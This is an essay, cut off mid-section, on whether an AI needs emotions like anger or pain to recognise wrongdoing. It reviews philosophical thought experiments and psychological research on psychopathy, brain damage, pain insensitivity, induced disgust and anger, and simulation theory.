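Yudkowsky thinks an AI could do without pain as well. If it trips on a banana peel and breaks a toe, it can reason that more stress on the fracture would slow it down later, and that it should pay less attention to whatever distracted it. Such reasoning could replace pain as a warning of damage and a way of learning from mistakes. It is less clear that a mind without pain could understand why pain is bad for those who feel it, and many of the worst wrongs consist of causing pain.

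Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that a person gains new knowledge about what there is reason to do when she first feels pain. He takes the idea from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Jackson argued that she learns something when she first sees red. Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, describes a version in which Mary was born unable to feel pain, as some people are, and knows all about the physiology of pain. She invents a cure, takes it and burns her hand.

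According to Kahane, when Mary learns what pain is like, she also learns that it is bad and why people should not inflict it on others. He is arguing against theories on which a person's reasons depend on what she already wants. Defenders of such theories can say that the burn gives Mary a new aversion, and with it a new reason to avoid burns. Kahane replies that she has made a discovery that these theories cannot explain.

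Some accounts of what happens to Mary are more modest. David Lewis held that people like her acquire only abilities, such as recognising and imagining the experience. Mørch thinks that Mary does learn a fact, namely why people try to avoid pain, but that this is a matter of psychology. That is compatible with Kahane's claim but doesn't establish it. Someone who denies that anything is objectively good or bad can accept Mørch's account and hold that Mary's judgement "this is bad" expresses her new aversion. Kahane answers that the badness of pain seems to force itself on us just as its feeling does. *Against meta-ethical hedonism* criticises arguments of this type, which defend objective value by relying on special access to the value of pleasure and pain. A strong enough aversion would presumably produce the same powerful appearance of badness whether or not pain was objectively bad.

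Whether a reasoner that has never suffered can know how bad pain is depends on what makes pain bad. If pain is bad only because people dislike it, the reasoner can find out how bad it is by learning how much they dislike it. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, argues that even if pain is bad only when someone dislikes it, the badness may still be due to how it feels. Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, invites doubters to press a hand against a hot skillet and ask whether that experience is bad. Lee argues that anyone who knows how extreme pain feels is in a position to know that it is bad, and that someone who knows only its causes and effects arguably is not.

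Yet Mary could have known before the burn that people in pain beg for it to stop and give up almost anything to end it. If she had asked, they would have told her that it was bad. Similarly, someone born blind can know that a traffic light is red because people who can see have told her. Mary seems to have had at least this kind of knowledge about pain, so her first burn may give her something closer to what Srinivasan calls appreciation. An AI in her position could tell that torture is wrong from how strongly the victims object. It would be at a disadvantage with victims who cannot report what they feel, such as animals in distress, although humans often misjudge those cases too.

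Kahane's argument also doesn't cover much of the harm to Nadia, who would have lost the credit and the promotion even if she had never found out and had felt no distress. Lee applies the theory only to the value of experiences and assumes that claims about moral obligation need other support.

The argument is much weaker when applied to anger. Suppose a scientist who knows everything about anger except how it feels watches Colin's presentation and becomes angry for the first time. She learns what anger is like, and perhaps why angry people act as they do. But her anger would have felt the same if Nadia's name had been on the slides and she had missed it, even though Colin would have done nothing wrong. The burn is different because Kahane and Lee call the experience itself bad. Colin's wrong lies in what he did, so feeling angry cannot reveal it in the way that feeling pain might reveal that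 pain is bad.

### A person without desires or emotions

In *Agents that act for reasons* (2024), Campolo imagines a person under a curse that removes every positive and negative feeling. She feels no pain, fear or sadness, has no fun and isn't curious. She cannot die or lift the curse. She still understands the world as well as before, so she can tell that someone else is feeling good, but she cannot imagine or remember what that is like.

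Campolo uses the philosopher Michael Huemer's division of motives into appetites, emotions, concern for one's own interests, and impartial reasons such as fairness. The curse removes the appetites and emotions. It also leaves the cursed person with few interests of her own, since nothing can hurt or please her. Campolo guesses that at least some people in this state would help others, because nothing else would seem worth doing, and concludes that an AI in a similar one could act morally for the same reason.

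The curse might equally leave people doing nothing. Campolo assumes that something would still seem worth doing. A follower of Hume would deny this, arguing that the cursed woman could work out how to help Nadia by reasoning, but that reasoning could not make her want to. Campolo asks readers whether they would start behaving immorally if they noticed that harming others gave them pleasure. Most would presumably say no, which suggests that people don't behave well merely for the pleasure of it. But someone who resists a cruel pleasure may do so out of sympathy or shame, which the cursed woman lacks.

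She also had feelings before the curse. She may have learned what betrayal is by suffering it, and Campolo allows that people might need emotional states to develop an accurate understanding. Her case therefore doesn't show that a machine that never had feelings could learn right from wrong.

### What intuitions about such cases can establish

The cursed woman is a counterexample to the claim that anger is necessary by definition only if she has moral understanding. Campolo stipulates that her understanding is intact, but Prinz would deny that it could include moral understanding, as he would for Srinivasan's unmoved woman. Readers who find the cursed woman's judgements genuine have a reason to doubt Prinz's theory, but not proof that it is false. Even if they are right, her case doesn't count against Gibbard, who requires only that she understand other people's anger, which she does.

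Yudkowsky's example relies less on stipulation, because he spells out each of the AI's inferences and readers can check whether they are sound. By checking, readers can also find the gap between hostility and wrongdoing. The gap is easy to miss because readers already think that punching an unoffending stranger is wrong and may assume the AI does too. Yudkowsky blames this kind of mistake on instincts that evolved when humans were the only intelligent minds around. The same instincts could also mislead readers in the other direction, by making a calm judge seem incompetent merely because she is unlike anyone they have met.

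Intuitions about Mary have not settled much either. Philosophers have argued about the thought experiment since 1982, and Jackson later rejected his original conclusion. Philosophers agree fairly widely that something changes when Mary leaves the room, but they disagree about whether it is her knowledge, her abilities or her way of thinking about facts she already knew.

None of these cases bears on whether anger makes a judge more reliable, which is an empirical question. Campolo's guess about what people would do under the curse is also an empirical claim. Readers cannot confirm it by imagining themselves in her place, because they still have the feelings that the curse would remove.

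## Studies of people who lack an emotion

Some people lack particular feelings, though nobody lives under Campolo's curse. Offenders with psychopathy show little guilt or remorse. Damage to one part of the frontal lobes can dull compassion and shame, and a few people are born unable to feel pain. Researchers have tested the moral judgement of the offenders and the brain-damaged patients, and asked people who never feel pain to estimate how much others are suffering.

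If even one person can recognise wrongs without being able to feel guilt, then guilt isn't strictly necessary for recognising them. Neuropsychologists call this kind of separation between two abilities a dissociation. Finding people who lack both abilities would be much weaker evidence that guilt is necessary, because a single injury may destroy two independent abilities that rely on neighbouring tissue. The failure to recognise wrongs could also cause the lack of guilt, since someone who doesn't see that an act is wrong has no reason to feel guilty about it.

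It is hard to find a clear exception to the claim that people need an emotion such as anger to recognise wrongdoing. Most patients have less of an emotion, not none, so a defender of the claim can say that what remained was enough. The person must also recognise wrongs for herself, not just repeat what others call wrong. To refute the claim that people need the emotion to learn to recognise wrongs, she must have lacked it all her life. Partial deficits are more informative about whether the emotion makes people's judgements more reliable.

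### Telling moral wrongs from broken rules

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt and empathy. Researchers usually assess prisoners for it with the Psychopathy Checklist. An interviewer talks to the prisoner, reads their records and gives them a score of up to 40.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths grasp the moral/conventional distinction, the difference between acts that are wrong regardless of the rules and acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them. Levy (2013) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three draw this distinction. They accept talking in class if the teacher allows it, but not hitting or pulling hair. Blair told stories about such misbehaviour to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals, and asked whether each act would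 still be wrong if the rules permitted it. The other offenders generally distinguished the two kinds of act, but the psychopaths generally did not. The psychopaths also mentioned the victim's suffering less often when explaining why an act was wrong.

Several philosophers, including Prinz, took this as evidence that people without normal emotions cannot understand moral wrongness. But someone who saw moral rules as mere conventions should have said that hitting is fine once the teacher allows it. Blair's psychopaths made the opposite mistake and said that even talking in class would still be wrong with the teacher's permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed to improve their chances of release. Levy mentions another possibility, that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

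Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task to remove the incentive to condemn everything. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of acts, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick out that half. Total psychopathy score did not predict performance, but offenders who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist, which covers traits such as shallow feelings and lack of remorse, did somewhat worse. According to Levy, intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance.

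Levy argues that the new format also changed what the task measured. Blair had asked offenders for their own opinions, whereas the retest in effect asked them to predict which acts most people would call wrong. Offenders could do this while using "wrong" only in Hare's inverted-commas sense. Knowing that half the acts belonged in each category also helped them. The retest therefore removes the best reason for thinking that psychopaths cannot recognise moral wrongs, but doesn't show that they can. Aharoni and colleagues similarly conclude that there are insufficient data to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

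*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a more direct study, which asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people differed only in how well they understood society's standards, their traits should have been equally closely related to both sets of answers. The results suggested that they differ in both their understanding of those standards and their personal standards. The participants were members of the public with more or fewer psychopathic traits, so diagnosed psychopaths might answer differently.

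The moral/conventional task is a rough test of recognising wrongs because it treats an act as a moral wrong only if permission could not make it acceptable. Levy points out that boxers give up their right not to be punched, though punching people is usually a moral matter. Permission can also make it acceptable to take credit for someone else's work. A politician may deliver a speechwriter's words as her own, and Colin would have done nothing wrong if Nadia had agreed to let him take the credit. Someone who understood this might answer "it depends" and score worse on the task.

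### How large the deficit is

Other researchers have used sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people approve of flipping a switch to divert it towards one person instead, but far fewer approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it.

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. Every group was less willing to cause harm with their own hands than at a distance, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. Yet a stressful test raised the stress hormone cortisol in the two comparison groups but did not raise it significantly in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues concluded that emotional processes are not necessary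 for judging moral dilemmas.

With only 14 psychopathic offenders, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference. On four of the eleven personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, the psychopathic offenders were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to say they would cause it. Another limitation is that participants answered the question "Would you do it?", which measures a decision rather than a moral judgement. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that French students with more psychopathic traits made different choices in dilemmas but judged the acts much as other students did.

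*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined the conflicting results of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The overall correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.16 for sacrificial dilemmas. For tests of moral reasoning, which ask people to rank or give reasons for a decision, it was 0.10 and not statistically significant. The true figures may be lower, since the correlation was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones.

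These effects are small, and even the 0.16 may not indicate a deficit. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as atypical, but many moral philosophers defend that choice, and few people would say those philosophers fail to recognise wrongdoing. The analysis also left out the moral/conventional task. Most participants were students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires about their own personalities. Only two of the samples given dilemmas, totalling 80 people, had been assessed with the revised Psychopathy Checklist. The analysis is therefore good evidence that somewhat callous people judge much as others do, but much weaker evidence about people who feel no guilt.

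Marshall and colleagues separately analysed questionnaires about which considerations matter to people's moral judgements. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17). They could be failing to see that harm and unfairness are wrong, or they could equally see it and not care, like the co-worker who explains exactly what Colin did but isn't bothered by it.

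Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, asked members of the public to judge acts that injured people and acts that frightened them. Psychopathic traits made little difference to judgements about injury but a larger difference to judgements about causing fear. Cardinale and Marsh argue that ordinary moral dilemmas miss this difference because they test abstract principles, which people can apply without responding to anyone's distress. The study is some of the better evidence that a person with a weak emotional response can overlook a particular kind of wrong.

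In other cases, a weak emotional response may be an advantage. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked 20 psychopathic and 25 other offenders about harms that were deliberate, attempted or accidental. The psychopathic offenders differed only in judging accidental harms more permissible, which Young and colleagues attribute to a weaker emotional response to the victim's injury. But someone who harms a friend through an innocent mistake has the plea that Strawson describes, "He didn't know", so the psychopathic offenders were arguably right to condemn him less.

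### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps produce emotional responses and helps them influence decisions. In a 2007 paper in *Nature*, Michael Koenigs and colleagues studied six people who had suffered damage to both sides of this region as adults. They compared these patients with twelve healthy people and twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

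The six patients answered much as the others did when the harm was impersonal. They also rejected personal harms that had no good excuse, such as killing someone for personal gain. But they were considerably more likely to say they would commit a repellent act to save several lives, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill everyone in hiding. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists about ten studies with similar results in people with frontal injuries or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes, and suggests that such people find the thought of harming someone less upsetting. Consistent with this, patients with ventromedial damage show weaker arousal when they consider such acts, as measured by skin-conductance tests, which detect tiny changes in sweating.

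Damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory and for imagining scenes, has the reverse effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage approved of sacrificing one person to save several less often than healthy people did, and had stronger skin-conductance responses. Together, results from the two groups of patients are good evidence that emotional arousal influences decisions about sacrificing people. But reasonable people disagree about these dilemmas, so a shift towards either answer is not obviously a failure to recognise a wrong. Koenigs's patients gave the usual answers in cases where nearly everyone agrees.

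People with ventromedial damage do less well with failed attempts. They judge acts mostly by their outcomes and neglect intentions, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of studies of brain-damaged patients. Suppose the directors had already known who built the tool, so that Colin's attempt to take the credit failed. Most people would still think he had tried to wrong Nadia, but these patients might see little to object to. This looks like a real failure to recognise wrongdoing, but a lack of emotion may not be the cause. The review suggests that the patients have trouble using any information beyond what is in front of them, including other people's intentions. A reasoner with no emotions but a good grasp of intentions needn't have the same problem.

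### Judging a pain one has never felt

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are the closest real counterparts to Mary before her cure. They can burn or cut themselves without noticing, and many have serious injuries by adulthood. In a 2006 study, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked twelve of them to judge how much pain other people were in.

The patients knew in general terms what sort of thing hurts. But when Danziger and colleagues described painful events to them, the patients' estimates of the pain were lower and more varied than those of people who feel pain normally. The patients also gave lower estimates, and reported less distress, when they watched film clips of injuries without the victims' cries and expressions. They could tell from faces who was in pain about as well as other people could. Patients with more emotional empathy gave estimates closer to normal, and this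 link was much weaker in the comparison group.

A person who has felt a burn can apparently use the memory to estimate how much someone else's burn hurts, while a person without such memories has to rely on the victim's reactions. Later brain scans by Danziger's group are consistent with this. *Walking a fine line*, an article on empathy in doctors, reports that seeing someone else in pain activated the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex in both patients and comparison participants. In the patients, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also rose with their scores for emotional empathy.

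People who have never felt pain can still recognise it in others, which counts against the strict claim that one must have a feeling to know about it. They are less reliable when the victim shows no sign of pain, which matters for wrongs such as neglecting a patient who cannot speak. These people might be able to correct their underestimates, since they could presumably learn from other people's ratings how much a given injury hurts. They can also be frightened, sad or sorry for someone, so Danziger's results leave open how well a mind with no unpleasant feelings would recognise pain in others.

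### Learning right from wrong without the emotion

Koenigs's patients grew up with their emotions intact. Those who think moral judgement needs emotion can therefore reasonably reply that the patients may have learned what is wrong through guilt and sympathy, and kept that knowledge after losing much of the feeling. If so, their judgements show that an adult can apply moral knowledge with reduced emotion, but not that anyone could acquire it that way.

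To test this, researchers have studied people who suffered the same damage in early childhood. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described a woman of 20 and a man of 23 who had been injured before they were sixteen months old. Both came from stable homes, yet both lied and stole and showed little sign of guilt. Patients injured as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually explain the rules they are breaking. The two patients injured in infancy reasoned about moral problems at the level of young children, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar contrast in a larger group in 2014. People injured while growing up were more likely to endorse breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit, whereas people injured as adults rejected such acts as often as anyone else.

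This is the best support in the patient studies for the claim that people need emotion to learn morality. But the samples are small, and the damage affects more than emotion. Anderson's two patients also planned badly and failed to learn from punishment in a gambling task. A child who cannot learn from the consequences of her actions will have difficulty with morality even if emotion itself contributes nothing.

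In *The emergence of psychopathy* (2006), Blair argues that genetic differences make signs of punishment less salient to some children. The amygdala, a structure involved in fear and emotional learning, then fails to link harmful acts with their unpleasant consequences, so the children don't learn to avoid those acts. On this account, a missing emotion disrupts moral learning by depriving the child of a training signal. Another source of the same information might replace that signal. Levy similarly suggests that people who cannot grasp moral norms through victims' distress might still learn them as a system of rules or through ideas of virtue.

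Psychopathic offenders' emotional deficits usually date from childhood, so an earlier life with normal guilt and empathy can't explain their nearly normal scores. However, *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals?*, a report from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a wider range of unusual moral attitudes in juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits than researchers have found in adults, and offers two possible explanations. Their moral reasoning may mature with age, in which case people with weak emotions do learn morality, but late. Or they may get better at giving acceptable answers, in which case the studies of adults overestimate what psychopaths understand. Following the same people from adolescence into adulthood, and asking for their own views as well as society's, would help to decide between these explanations.

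None of these groups lacks anger. A short temper counts towards a diagnosis of psychopathy, and Koenigs and colleagues noted that their patients had poorly controlled anger and frustration even though they felt little compassion, shame or guilt. In a separate experiment, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had such patients play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than healthy players did.

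The deficits these patients do have may also concern a different part of morality from the one anger serves. Blair, Marsh and Finger (2006), in *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality*, link the amygdala and part of the frontal cortex to moral concern about harming others. They link social conventions to a neighbouring frontal region that is involved in anger and in responding to angry faces. If they are right, an emotional response to the victim's distress matters most for recognising cruelty, while anger matters more for learning conventions such as not jumping queues.

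Prinz can accept all of this, since a psychopath who is furious at being cheated has at least part of the emotional disposition that his theory requires. Psychopaths are therefore a poor model for a machine with no emotions, although writers on robot ethics often compare the two. The findings are evidence against the claim that moral judgement strictly requires normal guilt or empathy, since people with very little of either still make most of the same judgements as everyone else. Testing whether it requires anger would take people who have never been able to get angry but have normal intelligence and a normal understanding of other minds.

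## Experiments that induce or block an emotion

Researchers have not found such people, but they can change what ordinary volunteers feel for a few minutes. Some experimenters make people disgusted or angry and then ask them to judge a stranger's conduct. Others have since tried this technique on language models. Other experiments dampen an emotion or the feeling of pain, and test whether people become worse at noticing it in someone else. Experimenters assign the treatment at random, so the groups should not differ beforehand, whereas offenders with psychopathy may differ from other offenders in much besides emotion.

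### Disgust and harsher verdicts

Most experimenters have chosen to induce disgust rather than anger. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, explain why. People usually get angry because they think someone has done something wrong, so an experimenter who makes them angry may also be giving them a reason to condemn. A foul smell can disgust people without any thought of wrongdoing, so if it changes their moral judgments, the feeling itself is probably responsible.

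In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt published the earliest experiment of this kind. They hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". Participants then judged misconduct more harshly when the story describing it contained their word. Later experimenters induced disgust with a fart spray, a filthy desk, and a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which an addict searches a toilet for his drugs.

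Disgust could make people condemn a wrong more harshly, or it could make them condemn an act they would otherwise have considered innocent. Landy and Goodwin call the first effect amplification and the second moralization. They combined the results of 50 experiments on amplification, with about 5,000 participants, and 13 on moralization. The table gives the average effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the disgusted and comparison groups in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

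| Effect of disgust | All experiments | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher verdicts on wrongs | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Harsher verdicts on innocent acts | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Published experiments found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured positive results. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the amplification effect fell to −0.01. Even the uncorrected effect of 0.11 would explain only about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements.

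Tastes and smells seemed to work better than pictures, with an average effect of 0.37. Much of the interest in taste came from a 2011 experiment by Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz, in which 57 people drank a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water while judging six stories. Compared with water, the tonic made verdicts harsher by 1.09 standard deviations, a very large effect. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reported 11 repetitions of the experiment with 1,137 people in all. Participants found the tonic disgusting, as intended, but their average rating of wrongness on a scale from 0 to 100 was 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. These small differences give little support to the original finding.

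Even where disgust appears to have an effect, something else may be responsible. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. In their first experiment, the people with a hand in ice water gave the most severe verdicts, so discomfort alone may make judgements harsher. Landy and Goodwin also suspect that some participants disapproved of the addict in the film, or resented the experimenter who had seated them at a greasy desk. Their harsher verdicts would then come partly from judging that somebody had behaved badly, which researchers had used disgust to rule out.

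### Making a verdict harsher and making it possible

Evidence of moralization would support sentimentalism more than evidence of amplification, since a feeling that made an innocent act seem wrong would be producing the judgement by itself. Wheatley and Haidt tested this with a story about Dan, a student representative who picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Participants whose trigger word was in the story rated his conduct as more wrong, and a few of them said he seemed to be up to something.

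However, their average rating was only about 14 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 3 for the others. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, objects that most disgusted participants still did not think Dan had done wrong. Similarly, the pooled moralization effect of 0.21 shows that ratings of innocent acts rose slightly, not that people came to regard those acts as wrong. It also comes from only a few experiments, and the unpublished ones did not show a statistically significant effect.

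Even a large moralization effect would show only that disgust can be sufficient for a moral verdict. The claim that an AI needs emotions to recognise wrongdoing requires that they be necessary, and inducing an emotion cannot show this. The people who drank water in Ghelfi's study had no induced disgust, yet they readily condemned a politician who took bribes. A sentimentalist can reply that they still had their ordinary emotional reactions to the story. Landy and Goodwin accept that unmeasured reactions, perhaps including anger, could be driving such judgements. Testing this would require removing those reactions and seeing whether the verdicts disappeared.

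May (2018) reviews the wider evidence in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* and finds no compelling evidence that mere feelings are necessary or sufficient for moral judgement. But May allows that emotions can help reasoning by drawing attention to what someone did and its consequences.

### Anger carried over from something else

In 2013, Angelika Seidel and Prinz used sounds to compare anger with disgust. Discover's *How does listening to the sound of vomiting affect moral judgements?* (2013) describes the method. Some participants heard harsh "noise music", chosen to make them angry, and others heard someone vomiting. One story they judged was about plane crash survivors who eat a dead boy. The noise made people judge harm and unfairness more severely, and the vomiting had the same effect on their judgments of "crimes against nature" such as cannibalism.

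The result for disgust looks doubtful. Landy and Goodwin calculated its effect as 0.92 among 54 people who judged offences against purity and −0.06 among 59 who judged other offences. But across all the experiments they analysed, disgust had almost the same tiny effect on both kinds. An unpublished experiment played 53 people recordings of burping and vomiting and found no effect on either kind, though the recordings may not have disgusted people enough. The result for anger matters more for a case like Colin's, which involves unfairness. Landy and Goodwin's analysis did not cover anger, and nobody seems to have tested the result in a study as large as the bitter-drink one.

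Other experiments suggest that anger makes people less careful. In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed participants either a film clip that made them angry or a neutral one. In what seemed to be a separate study, the participants then assigned responsibility and punishment in four fictional cases of harm. Those who had seen the clip that made them angry considered fewer facts, and their anger carried over into how much they blamed and punished the defendants.

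Both effects were weaker when participants knew they would have to account for their decisions to an audience. According to Harvard's profile of Jennifer Lerner (2009), the audience was well informed and participants did not know its views in advance, so they could not simply say what it wanted to hear.

In *Rage and reason*, the same researchers (Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) then tested whether anger stops affecting people's judgements once someone has dealt with its cause. They recruited 133 students and showed most of them a film of a man beating up a helpless teenager. They told some viewers that the man had been punished, others that he had escaped punishment on a technicality, and the rest nothing about his fate. All three groups became about equally angry. Among the 29 who thought he had escaped punishment, differences in anger explained 51% of the variation in how harshly they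 treated people in unrelated cases of negligence. In the other groups, including one that did not see the film, anger explained at most 3%.

The angry viewers who thought the man had escaped also gave less weight to whether a defendant had meant harm. If they judged Colin, they might give too little weight to a genuine excuse, such as Nadia having agreed to leave her name off. This finding counts against the claim that anger generally makes a judge more reliable. But the experiments mainly measured how much people blamed and punished, which is part of holding someone to account, so they provide little evidence about whether anger is needed to see that an act is wrong.

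The anger in these experiments also came from something other than the case being judged. Nadia is angry about what Colin did to her, and her anger could direct her attention to the facts that matter, as Lorde and other feminist writers have argued. A test of this would compare angry judges with calm ones who know the same facts, but the easiest way to make people angry about a case is to tell them more about the wrong. Any improvement in their judgement could then come from the extra information.

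### Goldman's simulation theory

A bystander deciding how seriously Colin wronged Nadia might first work out how she feels. Psychologists and philosophers use the term "mindreading" for working out what someone else thinks, wants or feels. According to one account, theory-theory, people do this by applying general knowledge, such as that people get angry when others take credit for their work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues in *Simulating Minds* (2006) that people instead mostly use their own minds as models of other people's.

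Goldman describes a deliberate and an automatic form of simulation. In the deliberate form, the bystander imagines having Nadia's beliefs and wishes, lets her own emotional and decision-making processes respond to them, and attributes the result to Nadia. The bystander must also set aside anything Nadia doesn't know, such as the directors' plan to correct the record. Adam Smith asks something similar of an impartial spectator.

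The automatic form is faster and works from faces. Seeing Nadia scowl produces a faint anger in the bystander, or at least some of the brain activity that goes with it. The bystander classifies her own state as anger and attributes it to Nadia, usually without noticing. In a 2005 paper, Goldman and Chandra Sripada set out several ways this might happen. For example, the bystander might slightly copy the scowl, and the copied expression might then bring on the emotion, or the sight of the scowl might activate the brain's anger circuits directly.

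If Goldman is right, people represent someone else's anger by simulating it or by having a weak form of it, so a person who could not become angry should have particular trouble recognising anger in faces. This does not follow from theory-theory, because someone who lost the emotion could keep all their knowledge about it. Goldman and Sripada therefore rely on cases in which people lose both an emotion and the ability to recognise it in others. For example, some patients with lasting damage to the amygdala have trouble both feeling fear and recognising it. For anger, their main evidence is a drug experiment.

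### A dopamine blocker and angry faces

In 2002, Andrew Lawrence and colleagues gave healthy volunteers sulpiride, a drug that blocks some of the brain's dopamine receptors. Research on animals had linked dopamine to aggressive encounters, so the researchers expected the drug to interfere with recognising anger. The volunteers became worse at recognising angry faces but not other expressions. They could also still match photographs of unfamiliar people, so drowsiness or poor eyesight is an unlikely explanation.

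Goldman's theory predicts this, but the experiment did not show that the volunteers had become less able to feel anger. That part of the argument comes from the animal research. A drug, like a brain injury, can also disrupt two independent abilities at once.

No one seems to have published a repetition of the experiment with the same drug and task. In 2022, Bianca Schuster and colleagues gave healthy adults a different dopamine blocker, haloperidol, and asked them to identify emotions from the way people walked. The drug made some participants worse at this and others better, depending on their estimated baseline dopamine activity.

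Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine-producing cells, so it provides an indirect test, but the results are mixed. *Emotion Processing in Parkinson's Disease* describes a later study in which Lawrence and colleagues tested patients who had temporarily stopped their medication. These patients had trouble recognising angry faces but relatively little trouble with other emotions. Another group found that early-stage patients were worse at recognising every emotion except happiness. *Does Facial Amimia Impact the Recognition of Facial Emotions?* reports that patients who saw moving faces had no difficulty recognising anger, and suggests that still photographs may create or exaggerate the problem. These patients' dopamine medication could also have masked any difficulty.

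Sulpiride may impair the recognition of anger, but probably not by stopping people from copying angry expressions, which is one proposed mechanism. *Facial mimicry is not modulated by dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism* reports an experiment in which healthy people took either amisulpride, which is closely related to sulpiride, or a drug that blocks opioid receptors. Neither drug significantly reduced their tendency to copy smiles or angry expressions.

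### A sham painkiller and other people's pain

Evidence that people use their own feelings to understand others is stronger for pain. In 2015, Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave some of their 102 participants a pill with no active ingredient and told them it was a powerful painkiller. Many people feel less pain after taking a placebo like this, partly because the brain releases its own opioids. Each participant and another person then received painful electric shocks while a scanner recorded the participant's brain activity.

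Participants who had taken the placebo reported less pain from their own shocks and less empathy for the other person's pain. They also had less activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex, regions that respond both to one's own pain and to the sight of someone else's. In a second experiment, with 50 people, the researchers added naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. The drug cancelled the placebo's pain relief and brought empathy back towards normal.

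Later work by the same laboratory supports part of this result. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) write in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* that placebo studies consistently find reductions in both kinds of pain, but they consider the mechanism unclear. For example, participants who believe they have taken a strong painkiller might come to think of the shocks as mild.

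Two further experiments suggest that the effect has limits. In the first, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) treated one of each participant's hands with a placebo, then showed pictures of other people's injured hands (*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*). The treatment did not specifically reduce empathy for injuries to the matching hand, so people apparently don't simulate another person's injury in the same part of their own body.

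The second, *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022), compared 45 people who had taken a placebo painkiller with 45 who had not. It did not replicate the difference in empathy between the groups. But the placebo group put less physical effort into sparing someone else pain, and at the lowest level of help they chose to help less often. The placebo may therefore affect helping more reliably than empathy.

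Even if further studies confirm all these effects, those studies will only show how human brains do the task. A brain that already has circuits for anger and pain may reuse them to interpret other people, but a machine can have a different design. Programs that classify facial expressions learn from labelled photographs, without anything that works like anger. Some people also manage without the feeling, as Danziger's patients did when judging pain from faces.

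Recognising an emotion is also only one way to get evidence of wrongdoing. Nadia might hide her anger from the directors, or might not yet know what Colin has done. A bystander who could not read her face could still learn from the tool's revision history that she had built it.

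## Programs with anger or guilt written into them

If a program's anger is written as a separate rule, a programmer can quickly remove it and leave the rest of the program as it was, which nobody can do with a person's anger. Researchers have designed such programs since the early 1990s, often to make virtual characters behave believably. Many of the designs follow the theory in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins.

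### A rule for anger

In this theory, known as the OCC model after Ortony, Clore and Collins, people are pleased or displeased by events, depending on their goals. They approve or disapprove of actions, depending on their standards, which are their beliefs about what people ought to do. They also like or dislike objects. Displeasure at an event is called distress, and disapproval of someone else's action is called reproach. Anger combines the two, because an angry person disapproves of what someone did and is displeased by the resulting event.

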